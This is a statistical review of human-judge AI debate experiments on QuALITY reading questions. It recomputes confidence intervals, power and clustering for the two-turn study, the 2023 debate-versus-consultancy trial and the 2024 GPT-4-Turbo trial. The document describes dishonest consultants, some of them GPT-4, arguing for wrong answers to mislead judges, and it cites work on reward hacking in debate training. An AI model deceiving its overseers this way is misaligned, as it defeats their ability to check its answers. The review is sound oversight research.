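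Judges were more confident than expected. Several said in a survey that they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick an answer. The researchers therefore introduced a stricter scheme, intended to reward abstention below 75% certainty, and told judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly. Abstaining now earned 20 cents, while a slightly confident answer earned 35 cents if right and lost 17 if wrong, so the break-even point was about 71% certainty. Compared with abstaining, a random guess made with slight confidence now cost 11 cents on average, up from 2.5 cents under the earlier scheme (own arithmetic).

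All judges worked under the simple scheme first and the stricter one afterwards. By then they had more practice and had received feedback on their answers, so any difference between the schemes could be due to either experience or payment.

### Accuracy with and without arguments

The table gives the published percentages, with accuracy among answered questions added in the last column (own arithmetic).

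| Scheme and judgment | Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first | PS | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 81.4 |
| Simple, first | PSA | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 78.1 |
| Simple, second | PS | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| Simple, second | PSA | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| Stricter, first | PS | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 82.2 |
| Stricter, first | PSA | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.0 |
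| Stricter, second | PS | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| Stricter, second | PSA | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

Under the simple scheme, judges with arguments were 3.3 points less accurate at both judgments. Under the stricter scheme, the difference was −0.2 points at the first judgment and 0.0 at the second. The average over the two schemes is about −1.7 points.

### Thirteen judges

Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a 2×2×2 repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA). The three factors are arguments or none, first or second judgment, and simple or stricter payment, which gives eight combinations. "Repeated measures" means that every judge has a score for all eight, so the analysis compares judges with themselves. To test the effect of arguments, it takes each judge's average score over the four combinations with arguments and subtracts the average over the four without.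 It then tests whether the average of these differences is further from zero than we would expect from their spread.

The only F value in the paper is F(1,12) = 13.2, for the effect of the payment scheme on the seven-point slider. For a factor with two levels, the second number in brackets is the number of judges minus one, which implies 13 judges, not 16. The researchers do not explain what happened to the other three. They may have left before the stricter scheme began, which would have excluded them because the analysis needs scores in all eight combinations. The researchers found no significant effect of arguments on accuracy and published no F value for it. The calculations below assume that the accuracy analysis used the same 13 judges.

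For 13 judges, the 95% interval for the effect of arguments is:

average difference ± 2.18 × s/√13, or about ± 0.60 × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the judges' individual differences. The multiplier is 2.18 instead of 1.96 because 13 judges give only a rough estimate of s. The minimum detectable effect is about 0.85 × s. No value of s appears in the paper, so the next table uses three assumed values. Its figures are this report's own calculations, for the second judgment and accuracy among answered questions.

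| Spread between judges (s) | Simple scheme | Stricter scheme | Average of both | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −6.3 to −0.3 | −3.0 to +3.0 | −4.7 to +1.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 points | −9.4 to +2.7 | −6.0 to +6.0 | −7.7 to +4.4 | 8.5 |
| 15 points | −12.4 to +5.7 | −9.1 to +9.1 | −10.7 to +7.4 | 12.7 |

A spread of 5 points is probably too low for the simple scheme, because it would have made the 3.3-point drop in accuracy statistically significant, and the researchers say the drop was not. If they tested the drop on the same 13 judges, the spread must have been at least 5.5 points.

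### How many questions each judge answered

The number of questions matters because s combines real variation between judges with chance, which is larger when each judge gives few answers. If a judge gives m answers in each condition and is right about 80% of the time:

s² ≈ (real variation)² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2/m

The number of questions the judges answered does not appear in the main text, the appendices, or the NeurIPS workshop listing, which is titled *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The paper does not mention a data release either, but the published figures give two indirect clues to the number.

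The first comes from rounding, because only certain totals can produce the published percentages from whole numbers of judgments. For example, the first row of the results table fits 214 correct answers, 49 wrong answers and 23 abstentions out of 286. No smaller total fits both that row and the row for the second judgment. The smallest possible totals are 286 in PS and 309 in PSA under the simple scheme, and 270 and 218 under the stricter one (own arithmetic). Excluding abstentions, this is about 36 answers per judge in each condition across both schemes. The calculation assumes that the researchers pooled all judgments, that both judgments covered the same questions, and that the 13 judges made all the judgments. If the researchers instead averaged the judges' individual percentages, rounding provides no minimum.

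The second clue is the researchers' model of expected pay, which assumes 200 responses under each scheme. If each judge gave that many, split evenly between the two conditions and the two judgments, that makes 100 judgments of each kind per condition over both schemes, or about 85 after abstentions (own arithmetic). But the 200 may have been just a round number for setting the bonuses.

Chance alone produces a spread between judges of about 9 points with 36 answers per condition and about 6 points with 85. A spread of 5 points would have required each judge to answer 128 questions per condition and the arguments to affect every judge equally. Adding real variation of 5 to 10 points gives a total spread of roughly 8 to 14 points (own arithmetic), so the lower two rows of the table are more realistic than the first.

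### Which benefits the data exclude

If the total spread is 8 to 14 points, the upper end of the interval for the average over both schemes is between about 3 and 7 points (own arithmetic). The study therefore probably excludes a 10-point benefit from arguments and counter-arguments together. It also excludes a 5-point benefit if the spread is below about 11 points, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the published figures. Under most of these assumptions, it can't exclude a benefit of 2 or 3 points.

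The stricter scheme provides weaker evidence because it has only about half the answers. Chance therefore contributes more to the spread, and the upper end of the interval for this scheme alone is between about 6 and 10 points. The "no effect" that Parrish and colleagues report in the higher-stakes setting is an estimate close to zero with a wide margin on both sides.

The single-turn study, which had 194 judges, ruled out a gain from arguments of more than 1 or 2 points. If arguments added 4 points, an experiment with 13 judges and a spread of 10 points would usually miss the gain.

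Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they account only for the sampling of judges. If everyone judged questions from the same few stories, arguments that worked unusually badly for those stories would lower all 13 differences together, and this would not show up in the spread between judges. Without the number of stories, nobody can calculate how much to widen the intervals.

### Scoring the abstentions

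Accuracy among answered questions is also an imperfect measure, because judges choose which questions to answer. If arguments change which questions they skip, the two conditions are scored on different sets of questions. Under the stricter scheme, judges abstained 2 to 3 percentage points more often with arguments than without.

The table shows the effect of arguments under three ways of scoring an abstention (calculated for this report). Half credit assumes that an abstaining judge would have guessed if forced to answer, so it matches the single-turn study most closely.

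| An abstention counts as | Simple, first | Simple, second | Stricter, first | Stricter, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | −3.3 | −3.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | −2.6 | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| Half correct | −2.6 | −2.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Parrish and colleagues conclude that arguments are slightly harmful when judges have little reason to abstain, and that the trend disappears when they have more. This pattern depends on excluding abstentions. If abstentions count as wrong, arguments lower accuracy by 2 to 3 points in both cases.

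The ANOVA does not support the pattern either. A real difference between the schemes should appear as an interaction between arguments and payment, and the researchers found none. But the test was weak. The difference between the two effects is 3.3 points, and its margin of error is about 8.5 points either way, with a spread of 10 points under each scheme and independent errors (own arithmetic). The suggestion that arguments "may be more harmful in low-stakes settings" is therefore a hypothesis for another experiment, which would have to randomise the order of the two schemes.

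The slider responses are more informative about how judges used the arguments. Under the simple scheme, judges with arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges without them. Under the stricter scheme, they were slightly less likely to be either. None of these differences was significant, but they are consistent with the arguments sometimes persuading judges of the wrong answer.

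### The effect of the second turn

At the second judgment, comparing PSA with PS measures the combined effect of the arguments and counter-arguments. To isolate the effect of the second turn, we have to take how much judges with arguments improved between their two judgments and subtract the change among judges without arguments. The latter also improved or got worse, because they had another 5 minutes with the passage and presumably saw the snippets attached to the counter-arguments.

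Under the simple scheme, accuracy among answered questions fell by about 0.4 points both with and without counter-arguments. Under the stricter scheme, it rose by 0.9 points with counter-arguments and 0.8 without. The estimated contribution of the second turn is 0.0 points under the simple scheme and +0.2 under the stricter one (calculated here from unrounded figures). The negative estimates for arguments were already present at the first judgment, and the replies barely changed them.

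This comparison is probably more precise than the one between PSA and PS, because each judge answers the same question twice, so the question's difficulty for that judge largely cancels out. Its precision depends on how many answers changed, which the researchers did not report. If one answer in ten switched between right and wrong, and each condition had 300 answered questions, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, even if all the answers were independent (own arithmetic). So the data suggest that one round of replies made little difference, but they can't exclude a gain of a few points.

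The design also made it hard for the replies to help. Judges saw them only after searching the passage and committing to an answer, so a counter-argument could help only if it changed a judge's mind. Judges who saw the whole exchange before answering might have used it differently, but the experiment had no such group.

### Judges with little room to improve

Selecting the better half of the judges was a reasonable way to reduce careless answers, but it favored people who were accurate once they had the passage, and they need arguments least. With half credit for abstentions, judges without arguments scored about 79% under the simple scheme, compared with 73% in the same condition of the single-turn study. The longer time limit probably explains part of the increase.

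Accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Pang and colleagues found that the majority answer of unhurried readers was correct 89% of the time on the HARD subset, and Michael and colleagues estimated an upper limit of 92.5% for their own, more strictly filtered questions. If the limit is around 90%, judges could gain at most about 11 points in the two-turn study, compared with 17 in the single-turn study. Arguments that closed a quarter of that gap would have added about 3 points in the two-turn study and 4 in the single-turn study. With a spread of 10 points between judges, arguments in the two-turn study would have had to close about three-quarters of the gap to reach the minimum detectable effect (own arithmetic).

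A recent result with AI judges fits this explanation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, in debate training, an additional rebuttal helped when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge but gave no advantage in preliminary experiments with their standard judge. Human readers may behave differently, but this is a reason not to assume that the effect found with selected judges applies to weaker ones.

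Selection changes whom the result describes, but it does not bias the comparison between PS and PSA, since the same people judged in both. The Mechanical Turk workers in the first experiment were more like an overseer who can't check the source at all than these 16 judges were.

### "Not a helpful format"

The results support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's, which is that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading-comprehension questions. For selected judges who could search the passage for 5 minutes at a time, one argument and one reply on each side probably did not add 10 points to accuracy, and may have added nothing. Whether they added 3 points is unknown, so the experiment is inconclusive for anyone who would consider a gain of that size worth the effort of writing the arguments.

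The paper's conclusion also calls debate "potentially harmful" to accuracy. The data are compatible with this, since every estimate in the abstention table is zero or negative and the single-turn study also leaned towards a small harm. But with a spread of 10 points, the interval for the simple scheme, which had the largest estimated harm, still includes a benefit of almost 3 points. The introduction presents a non-significant difference as a finding when it says that accuracy "gets slightly *worse*" with arguments under weak incentives.

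Bowman was more careful in his comment, writing that the group still had hopes for debate in general, though not for this task or with such tight limits on time and discussion. Later descriptions give less of this context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says accurately that the two studies "failed to significantly improve judge accuracy", but introduces them as experiments in which the judge sees only short quotes from the text, when judges in both could open the full passage. Michael and colleagues give the time limit for both studies as 90 seconds, which is true only of the first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite the two together as showing that short debates "fail to improve judge accuracy on QuALITY". Readers could easily take the second study for an independent confirmation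 as strong as the first, but it reused the first study's arguments and had about a fifteenth as many judges.

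## The 2023 positive result under the same checks

In November 2023 the New York University group published a positive result from an experiment by Michael and colleagues. Judges who never saw the story chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which they questioned a single expert. The difference is statistically significant, with a reported p-value of 0.04. But it rests on 250 judgments, compared with thousands per condition in the single-turn study, and its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points (own arithmetic).

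### Debates that run until the judge stops them

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. To stop information leaking between debates, nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

The questions came from the HARD subset of QuALITY. Michael and colleagues kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that those readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context.

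A debate begins with the judge stating a probability for each answer. The two debaters, who have read the story, write opening statements without seeing each other's, and then take turns. Each turn has a limit of 750 characters, of which 250 can be snippets. After every round the judge can comment, ask questions and update the probabilities, then either stop or continue. The judge's score is:

score = log₂(final probability of the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

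Before the penalty, a judge who ends up assigning 90% to the correct answer scores −0.15, and one who assigns it 10% scores −3.32. Judges get the best average score by reporting their true beliefs. The penalty discourages them from continuing the debate until the debaters have revealed most of the story. Judges were paid by the hour, regardless of score, but they competed on a leaderboard.

In a consultancy, the single expert has twice as much space per turn as each debater. The judge knows which answer the expert is defending but not whether it is correct, so a dishonest consultant who refused to give evidence would look suspicious. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, which implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants, assuming equal numbers of each (own arithmetic). That is slightly better than in debates,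 so the whole estimated advantage of debate comes from the sessions with dishonest consultants.

The size of debate's advantage therefore depends on how often consultants are dishonest. On these figures, consultants who defended the correct answer nearly 90% of the time would have matched debate if judges had trusted them as much as before (own arithmetic). Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst case for current training methods, in which a person rates one AI system's answers, and they note that a real system may be right more than half the time.

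Judges clearly did better with debate than they would have by guessing. The interval for accuracy in debates runs from about 79% to 90% (own arithmetic), far above the 50% at which nearly all judges started. It is uncertain how much better judges do with two opposing experts than with one expert who may be lying.

### The difference and its p-value

The published accuracies are rounded, but they are enough to recover the counts. Only 71 correct answers out of 96 round to 74%, while either 129 or 130 out of 154 round to 84%. Michael and colleagues also sorted the wrong judgments by cause, and the shares they give for debates, such as 13% and 46%, fit 24 mistakes but not 25. The count for debates must therefore be 130. If all sessions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

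SE = √( 0.844 × 0.156/154 + 0.740 × 0.260/96 ) = 0.0535, or about 5.3 points

The estimate is 10.5 points and the margin of error is also 10.5, so the interval runs from 0 to 20.9 (own arithmetic).

An interval that touches zero usually corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, not 0.04. They differ slightly here because the standard test for two proportions calculates the standard error as if both conditions had the same accuracy. This gives a standard error of 5.2 points and a p-value of 0.043, which matches the published figure. With the continuity correction that some statistical software applies by default, the p-value is 0.063. Without the correction, one more wrong judgment in a debate would have raised it to 0.059. An appendix table counts 155 debates instead of 154, which would make the p-value 0.040 if the judge in the extra debate was right and 0.056 if wrong (own arithmetic).

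These variations hardly change the strength of the evidence, because p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly equivalent. They do show how easily the result can gain or lose the label "significant". The data fit a benefit of about 10 points best, but they are also compatible with 3 points or 18. A reader whose smallest effect of interest is 5 points can't tell from these data whether debate reaches it.

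The evidence that debates were shorter is much stronger. They lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and the interval for this difference runs from 0.8 to 1.8 rounds. The interval would exclude zero even with a design effect of 6 (own arithmetic). Judges also scored better on average in debates (−0.89) than in consultancies (−1.24). A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer 50% would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average, even though consultancy judges were right three-quarters of the time. The score penalises confident mistakes heavily and also deducts for extra rounds, which consultancies had more of. In an online discussion after publication, one of the researchers wrote that the result is best understood as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. On that reading, the case for debate is stronger than the accuracy figures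 alone suggest.

### How much a significant estimate overstates the effect

The minimum detectable effect was about 15 points (2.8 × 5.35, own arithmetic). Michael and colleagues' estimated upper limit of 92.5% was 18.5 points above consultancy, so debate would have had to close about four-fifths of that gap for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

When a study can reliably detect only large effects, a smaller effect reaches significance only if chance inflates the estimate. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes how to calculate this inflation. The analyst assumes a true effect, based on evidence from outside the study, and imagines repeating the study many times with the same standard error. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the assumed true effect. The same calculation gives the share of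 significant estimates that have the wrong sign. Observed power, which Hoenig and Heisey criticised, instead takes the assumed effect from the study's own estimate.

The table applies the method to the 2023 experiment, with a standard error of 5.35 points and a normal distribution (own arithmetic).

| Assumed true effect | Chance of significance | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign among significant results |
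|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 12.7 points | 6.35 | 15% |
| 5 points | 15% | 13.2 points | 2.65 | 1% |
| 10 points | 46% | 14.6 points | 1.46 | under 0.1% |
| 15 points | 80% | 16.9 points | 1.12 | under 0.1% |

If debate's true advantage over consultancy were 5 points, significant results from studies like this one would overstate it by a factor of about 2.65 on average. The actual estimate of 10.5 points would overstate it by a factor of 2.1. This is below the average because 10.5 points is close to the smallest estimate that could have been significant, whatever the true effect.

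The same selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that exaggeration grows as power falls and that, among significant results, the usual interval contains the true effect less often than it should when power is below 50%. If the true effect in this design were 5 points, the 95% intervals from significant results would contain it about 83% of the time (own arithmetic).

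The assumed effect is hard to choose. Neither 2022 experiment compared debate with consultancy, so their estimates can't be used directly, and Khan and colleagues did not publish their trials of AI debaters until 2024. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of values when there is little outside evidence. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and several colleagues object that a sceptic can always pick a true effect small enough to make a finding look exaggerated. They prefer to report either the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that reaches significance, or an estimate adjusted for selection. Here the critical effect size is about 10 points (own arithmetic), and it shows the main problem without assuming a true effect.

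Exaggeration also depends on someone having selected the result for being significant. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, questioned whether Gelman still recommended the calculations for regular use. Gelman replied below the post that he did, and that their main purpose is to understand selection on significance. If Michael and colleagues would have published any result, this kind of selection did not bias their estimate of 10.5 points. The group had published two null results in 2022, which supports that view. But readers also select, because a significant result attracts more attention than a null one. Someone who hears of this study because it was positive therefore has reason to expect an effect smaller than the estimate.

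A database of medical trials gives a rough idea of how much smaller the true effect might be. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) used estimates from 23,747 randomised trials to work out the distribution of true effects relative to their standard errors. It found that an estimate just significant at the 5% level typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. Its correction formula would reduce 10.5 points to about 6.6 (own arithmetic). Debate experiments may not resemble medical trials, and van Zwet and colleagues expect some statisticians to reject this use of averages even within medicine. Still, 6 or 7 points is a reasonable guess for someone with no other information about debate.

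### Judges, stories and dates

All the intervals so far treat the 250 sessions as independent. Michael and colleagues explain in an appendix why the sessions were not independent, and report several checks.

The main check is a mixed-effects model in which the log-odds of a correct judgment depend on the condition, the judge's general skill and the judge's particular skill in that condition. The estimated log-odds are 0.7 lower in consultancy than in debate (p = 0.0487). For a typical judge, this means accuracy of about 86% in debates and 75% in consultancies (own arithmetic), so allowing for differences between judges barely changes the estimate. Judges' skill at consultancy does vary in the model, with a standard deviation equivalent to about 10 percentage points of accuracy (own arithmetic), similar to the spread assumed for the two-turn study.

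With so few judges, the published p-value may be too low. Software for this kind of model commonly uses a normal approximation, which ignores the uncertainty in estimating how much judges vary. If the p-value came from that approximation, using a t distribution for 19 judges instead would give about 0.06 (own calculation). The correction would be larger if fewer than 19 people judged both conditions.

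The model has no random effect for stories. There were on average 2.87 debates and 1.88 consultancies per story, which implies about 54 stories with debates and 51 with consultancies. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within stories, the interval would run from −0.6 to +21.5 points, and with 0.2 from −1.2 to +22.1. The story counts and intervals are this report's own calculations, and the intervals don't account for any cancellation of story effects from stories that appeared in both conditions.

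Michael and colleagues looked for such clustering by comparing the variance of judges' correctness within stories with the variance overall. Strong clustering would make the variance within stories clearly lower. It was slightly higher for debates (0.15 within stories, 0.13 overall) and slightly lower for consultancies (0.19 within stories, 0.20 overall). This is evidence against strong clustering, but the within-story figure for debates has a margin of error of at least 0.04 (own arithmetic), so a correlation of 0.1 remains possible. Even weak clustering would move the lower end of the interval below zero, because it is already at zero.

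The model also doesn't account for differences between debaters. The same 19 people argued all of the human sessions, and a judge's chance of being right presumably depends on who is defending the correct answer. If stronger debaters defended the correct answer more often in debates than in consultancies, the estimated effect of the method would include the effect of their skill.

The experimenters also did not randomly assign sessions to debate or consultancy over the whole period. They collected data from February to August 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June. Participants joined and left during that period, and some worked much faster than others. The accuracy comparison is therefore partly between different people at different times.

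It is hard to say which condition this favoured. By summer, judges had spent months questioning experts and weighing snippets, which should have helped them in consultancies. But experts had also spent months defending wrong answers, which should have hurt the judges, especially with no opponent to correct false claims. Michael and colleagues write that participants were already experienced at debates when regular feedback sessions began, but were still learning how to handle consultancies. Much of the advice from those sessions was about exposing dishonest consultants, such as by asking for more text around a quotation or proposing a rival account of the story. The gap might have been smaller if judges had started consultancies with as much specific practice as they had in debates.

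A mixed model can adjust for a judge who is better or worse throughout, but not for one who improves between February and August. An analyst could separate the effect of practice from the effect of the method by comparing debates and consultancies from the same months, but this would mean discarding many of the debates. A new experiment could avoid the problem by assigning each judge's sessions to the two conditions at random.

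### The two judges who made no mistakes

The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Both co-wrote the paper, as one confirmed in the online discussion. Without those debates, accuracy falls from 84% to about 80% (94 out of 118, calculated for this report).

Comparing this 80% with the original 74% for consultancy would be unfair, because the same two people also judged consultancies, and removing two strong judges from only one condition would make that condition look worse than it is. One author wrote that the two judges did comparatively worse in the other conditions, but this was based on small numbers and the author did not give the figures. Suppose they judged 22 consultancies, the same share as for debates. Without them, debate's lead over consultancy would be about 5 points if they were right in 16 of those consultancies, and almost 11 if they were right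 in 20 (own arithmetic).

An analyst needs the individual records to find out which is closer. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) deposited the study's data in the university's archive as *Data for “Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts”*.

A fair check would drop every session judged by any of the six members of the research team, not just the two who scored highest. All six, including those who made mistakes, knew the hypothesis and could see which method they were judging, so they may have tried harder in debates without intending to. Dropping only these two because they scored highest would bias the estimate for debate downwards, since any group looks worse without its best performers. Dropping all six would leave a smaller sample and a wider interval.

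### The null result with AI debaters

Michael and colleagues also tested both methods with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the debater or consultant and human judges. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. The researchers report no difference between the methods, but the confidence interval for debate's advantage over consultancy runs from −14.6 to +10.4 points (own arithmetic). This barely excludes the 10.5-point benefit found with human debaters, and the minimum detectable effect was about 18 points.

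In their abstract, Michael and colleagues also report evidence from the four conditions that accuracy rises in debate and falls in consultancy when the debaters are more skilled. This matters for using debate as oversight, because a method that improves as AI systems become more capable would be worth more than a fixed gain of 10 points. The table gives each comparison behind the claim about skill. This report calculated the intervals from the counts implied by the published percentages, treating sessions as independent.

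| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate minus human consultancy | +10.5 | 0.0 to +20.9 |
| AI debate minus AI consultancy | −2.1 | −14.6 to +10.4 |
| Human debate minus AI debate | +6.3 | −4.1 to +16.7 |
| Human consultancy minus AI consultancy | −6.3 | −18.8 to +6.2 |
| Benefit of debate with humans minus benefit with AI | +12.6 | −3.7 to +28.8 |

The estimates are all in the direction the researchers expected, but neither the rise in debate nor the fall in consultancy is significant. The last row gives the direct test of whether debate's advantage depends on who is arguing, and its interval also includes zero. The difference is significant among humans and not among AI systems, but that is not enough to show that the two differences are unequal.

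Other evidence makes the claim more plausible. GPT-4 was clearly a weak debater. It supplied less than half as many snippets per round as people did, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. As a consultant, it was also bad at deception. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one, the reverse of the pattern with human consultants. But AI and human debaters differed in many ways besides skill. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest might explain its poor lying. If so, a more capable model with the same training would not necessarily be a better deceiver.

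### The public dispute over the result

Soon after publication, a commenter in the online discussion wrote that the headline result "sure does sound like nothingsauce". After looking at the error bars and sample sizes, the commenter noted that only one pair among the four conditions differed significantly, at p = 0.04, and asked whether the researchers had corrected for multiple tests. The commenter also suggested that an academic group would have presented any result as promising. Others replied that the group had already published two null results on debate.

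One author replied that he considered the result genuinely positive. He wrote that the comparison between human debate and human consultancy was the primary endpoint because the team expected the two methods to diverge as debaters became stronger. The researchers did not correct for multiple tests. He wished they had more data, but each human debate took about two person-hours, not counting training and supervision. He added that the experts knew more than the judges because they had read a story that takes about half an hour to read, and that this fairly small gap in knowledge would tend to limit the benefit of debate. The paper attributes the contrast with the 2022 null results to longer debates, questions from the judge and the hidden passage.

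Whether the lack of a correction matters depends on when the team chose the primary endpoint. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, and the simplest correction would multiply the p-value by six, to about 0.26 (own arithmetic). A comparison chosen in advance needs no such correction. The paper's framing supports treating debate versus consultancy as the primary comparison, since it presents consultancy as the baseline for debate and human debaters as the main test. But the team could not have fixed this endpoint before data collection began in February, because consultancy was not added until June. They could still have chosen it before seeing any consultancy results, and a dated analysis plan would have shown whether they did.

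The commenter, who was not optimistic about debate, also took the result as a sign that the effect was even smaller than they had expected. But the difference between 84% and 74% is measured too imprecisely to be more than weak evidence that debate helps or that its effect is small. The data support a small effect no better than a large one, because the interval still includes an advantage of 20 points.

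A second author argued that more careful judges could raise debate's accuracy to at least 90%. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so neither debater could answer their final reasoning. If one more round had corrected all eight of these mistakes without causing new ones, accuracy would have reached 138 out of 154, or about 90% (own arithmetic). That assumption is optimistic, because an extra round would also give dishonest debaters another chance to persuade judges who had stopped early with the correct answer, and the researchers analysed only the debates that judges got wrong.

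The sample was small because each session took so much time, and a more decisive experiment would need many more sessions. Detecting a rise from 74% to 84% with 80% probability would take about 256 sessions in each condition, or roughly 1,000 person-hours if a consultancy takes as long as a debate. Detecting a rise from 74% to 79% with the same probability would take about 1,120 sessions in each condition, or 4,500 person-hours (own arithmetic, assuming independent sessions).

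## Human-judge debate trials from 2024 to 2026

The 2023 experiment stayed small because two people had to argue every debate. AI debaters remove most of that work, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used them to collect almost four times as many judgments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they reported that human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no expert. Debate's lead over consultancy is about the same as in 2023, but the interval around it is less than half as wide.

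### A larger trial with AI debaters

The questions came from the HARD subset of QuALITY, and the judges never saw the stories. As in 2023, the researchers kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. The main test had 47 questions, each about a different story.

OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and the consultant. It wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn, and the researchers used the one rated most persuasive by a copy of the model that had no access to the story. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the exact matches. Sessions lasted three rounds. A consultant had up to 300 words per round and each debater had up to 150, so judges had at most 900 words to read under either method.

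Both methods had a static and an interactive version. In the static version, judges read a finished transcript, and in consultancies GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions on their behalf. In the interactive version, judges could ask their own questions between rounds.

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. This filter did not use the correct answers, which a real overseer would not have. But the researchers later found that ranking judges by agreement gave very similar results to ranking them by accuracy, so the filter still favoured accurate judges. The reported accuracies are therefore those of fairly capable judges, as in the two-turn study.

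Every judge received all 47 questions. The researchers rotated the four versions across judges and questions so that easy questions and strong judges would not be concentrated in one version. Judges got no feedback on their answers during the test.

### The interval for debate against consultancy

The test produced 953 judgments. Khan and colleagues do not give the number for each version, but the rotation implies about 238 per version and 477 per method. The published error rates fit this split. Error rates of 12% in 477 debates and 22% in 477 consultancies would give about 162 mistakes, and the reported total is 161.

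If the judgments were independent, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 14.7. A design effect of 2 would widen the interval to 3.3–16.7, and the interval would include zero only if the design effect exceeded about 4.5 (own arithmetic).

Khan and colleagues report that debate's lead was significant in both versions, with p = 0.001 for static and p = 0.048 for interactive sessions. They do not describe any correction for repeated judges or questions, and judging by the p-values, they probably made none or made one that changed little. With 238 independent judgments per version, leads of about 11.4 and 6.5 points would produce these p-values, and those leads average 9 points. With a design effect of 2, the average lead would have to be almost 13 points, which is too far from the reported 10 (own arithmetic, assuming two-sided tests).

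The large difference between the two p-values doesn't show that debate helps less when judges can ask questions. The two leads differ by about 5 points, with a margin of error of 9 (own arithmetic). Accuracy in debates was the same in both versions.

Every judge and every question appeared under both methods, so the missing correction matters only as far as debate's benefit varied across judges or questions. Judges differed much more in accuracy when a consultant defended the wrong answer than in debates, so some judges probably gained more from debate than others. If the benefit had a standard deviation of 10 points across the 21 judges and 15 points across the 47 questions, the interval would run from about 2 to 18 points, equivalent to a design effect of about 2.6 (own arithmetic).

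Khan and colleagues' voting experiments provide some evidence that judges' answers to the same question were not strongly correlated. When they combined up to six judgments per question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A simple majority of five independent judges, each right 88% of the time, would be right 98.6% of the time (own arithmetic). If judges had mostly failed on the same few questions, voting would have helped much less. This is only weak evidence about consultancies, where the variation was greater.

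Before the main test, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with different models, prompts and word limits. They said the main test was meant to get statistically significant results with their best models. Trying many setups can inflate an estimate if researchers report the best of several attempts. However, the main test used new questions, and debate had also beaten consultancy in all six of the smaller experiments that included both methods, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on one favourable test.

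### What the trial adds to the 2023 estimate

The 2023 estimate of 10.5 points was barely large enough to be significant, so there was good reason to suspect it was too high. In the 2024 trial, an estimate of 4.7 points would have been significant, or 6.7 with a design effect of 2 (own arithmetic). The trial's estimate of 10 points is well above both thresholds, so selection for significance is less of a concern. The guess of 6 or 7 points, based on medical trials, now looks a little low but is still inside the interval.

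The two experiments had different judges and debaters, but they were not fully independent. Bowman worked on both, and both used QuALITY questions with the story hidden. The second experiment therefore supports the first for this kind of task but provides little evidence about other tasks.

The 2024 trial also weakens the 2023 null result for AI debaters, in which debate's estimated advantage was −2.1 points. The two AI results differ by about 12 points, with an interval from −1.3 to +25.5 (this report's calculation, which treats judgments as independent). The difference could be due to chance or to the change from GPT-4 to a newer model with 16 attempts at each argument. Khan and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in 519 further judgments, with weaker models as debaters and consultants. Judges were less accurate when these models debated than when GPT-4-Turbo did, but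 the questions were different and may have been harder.

### Why debate leads by 10 points or by 28

Judges who heard a debate were 28 points more accurate than judges with no expert. The judges with no expert saw only a question and two possible answers about a story they had never read, so almost any information from the story could help them. Even a single consultant who defended the wrong answer half of the time raised accuracy from 60% to 78%. Replacing the consultant with two opposing experts added the other 10 points.

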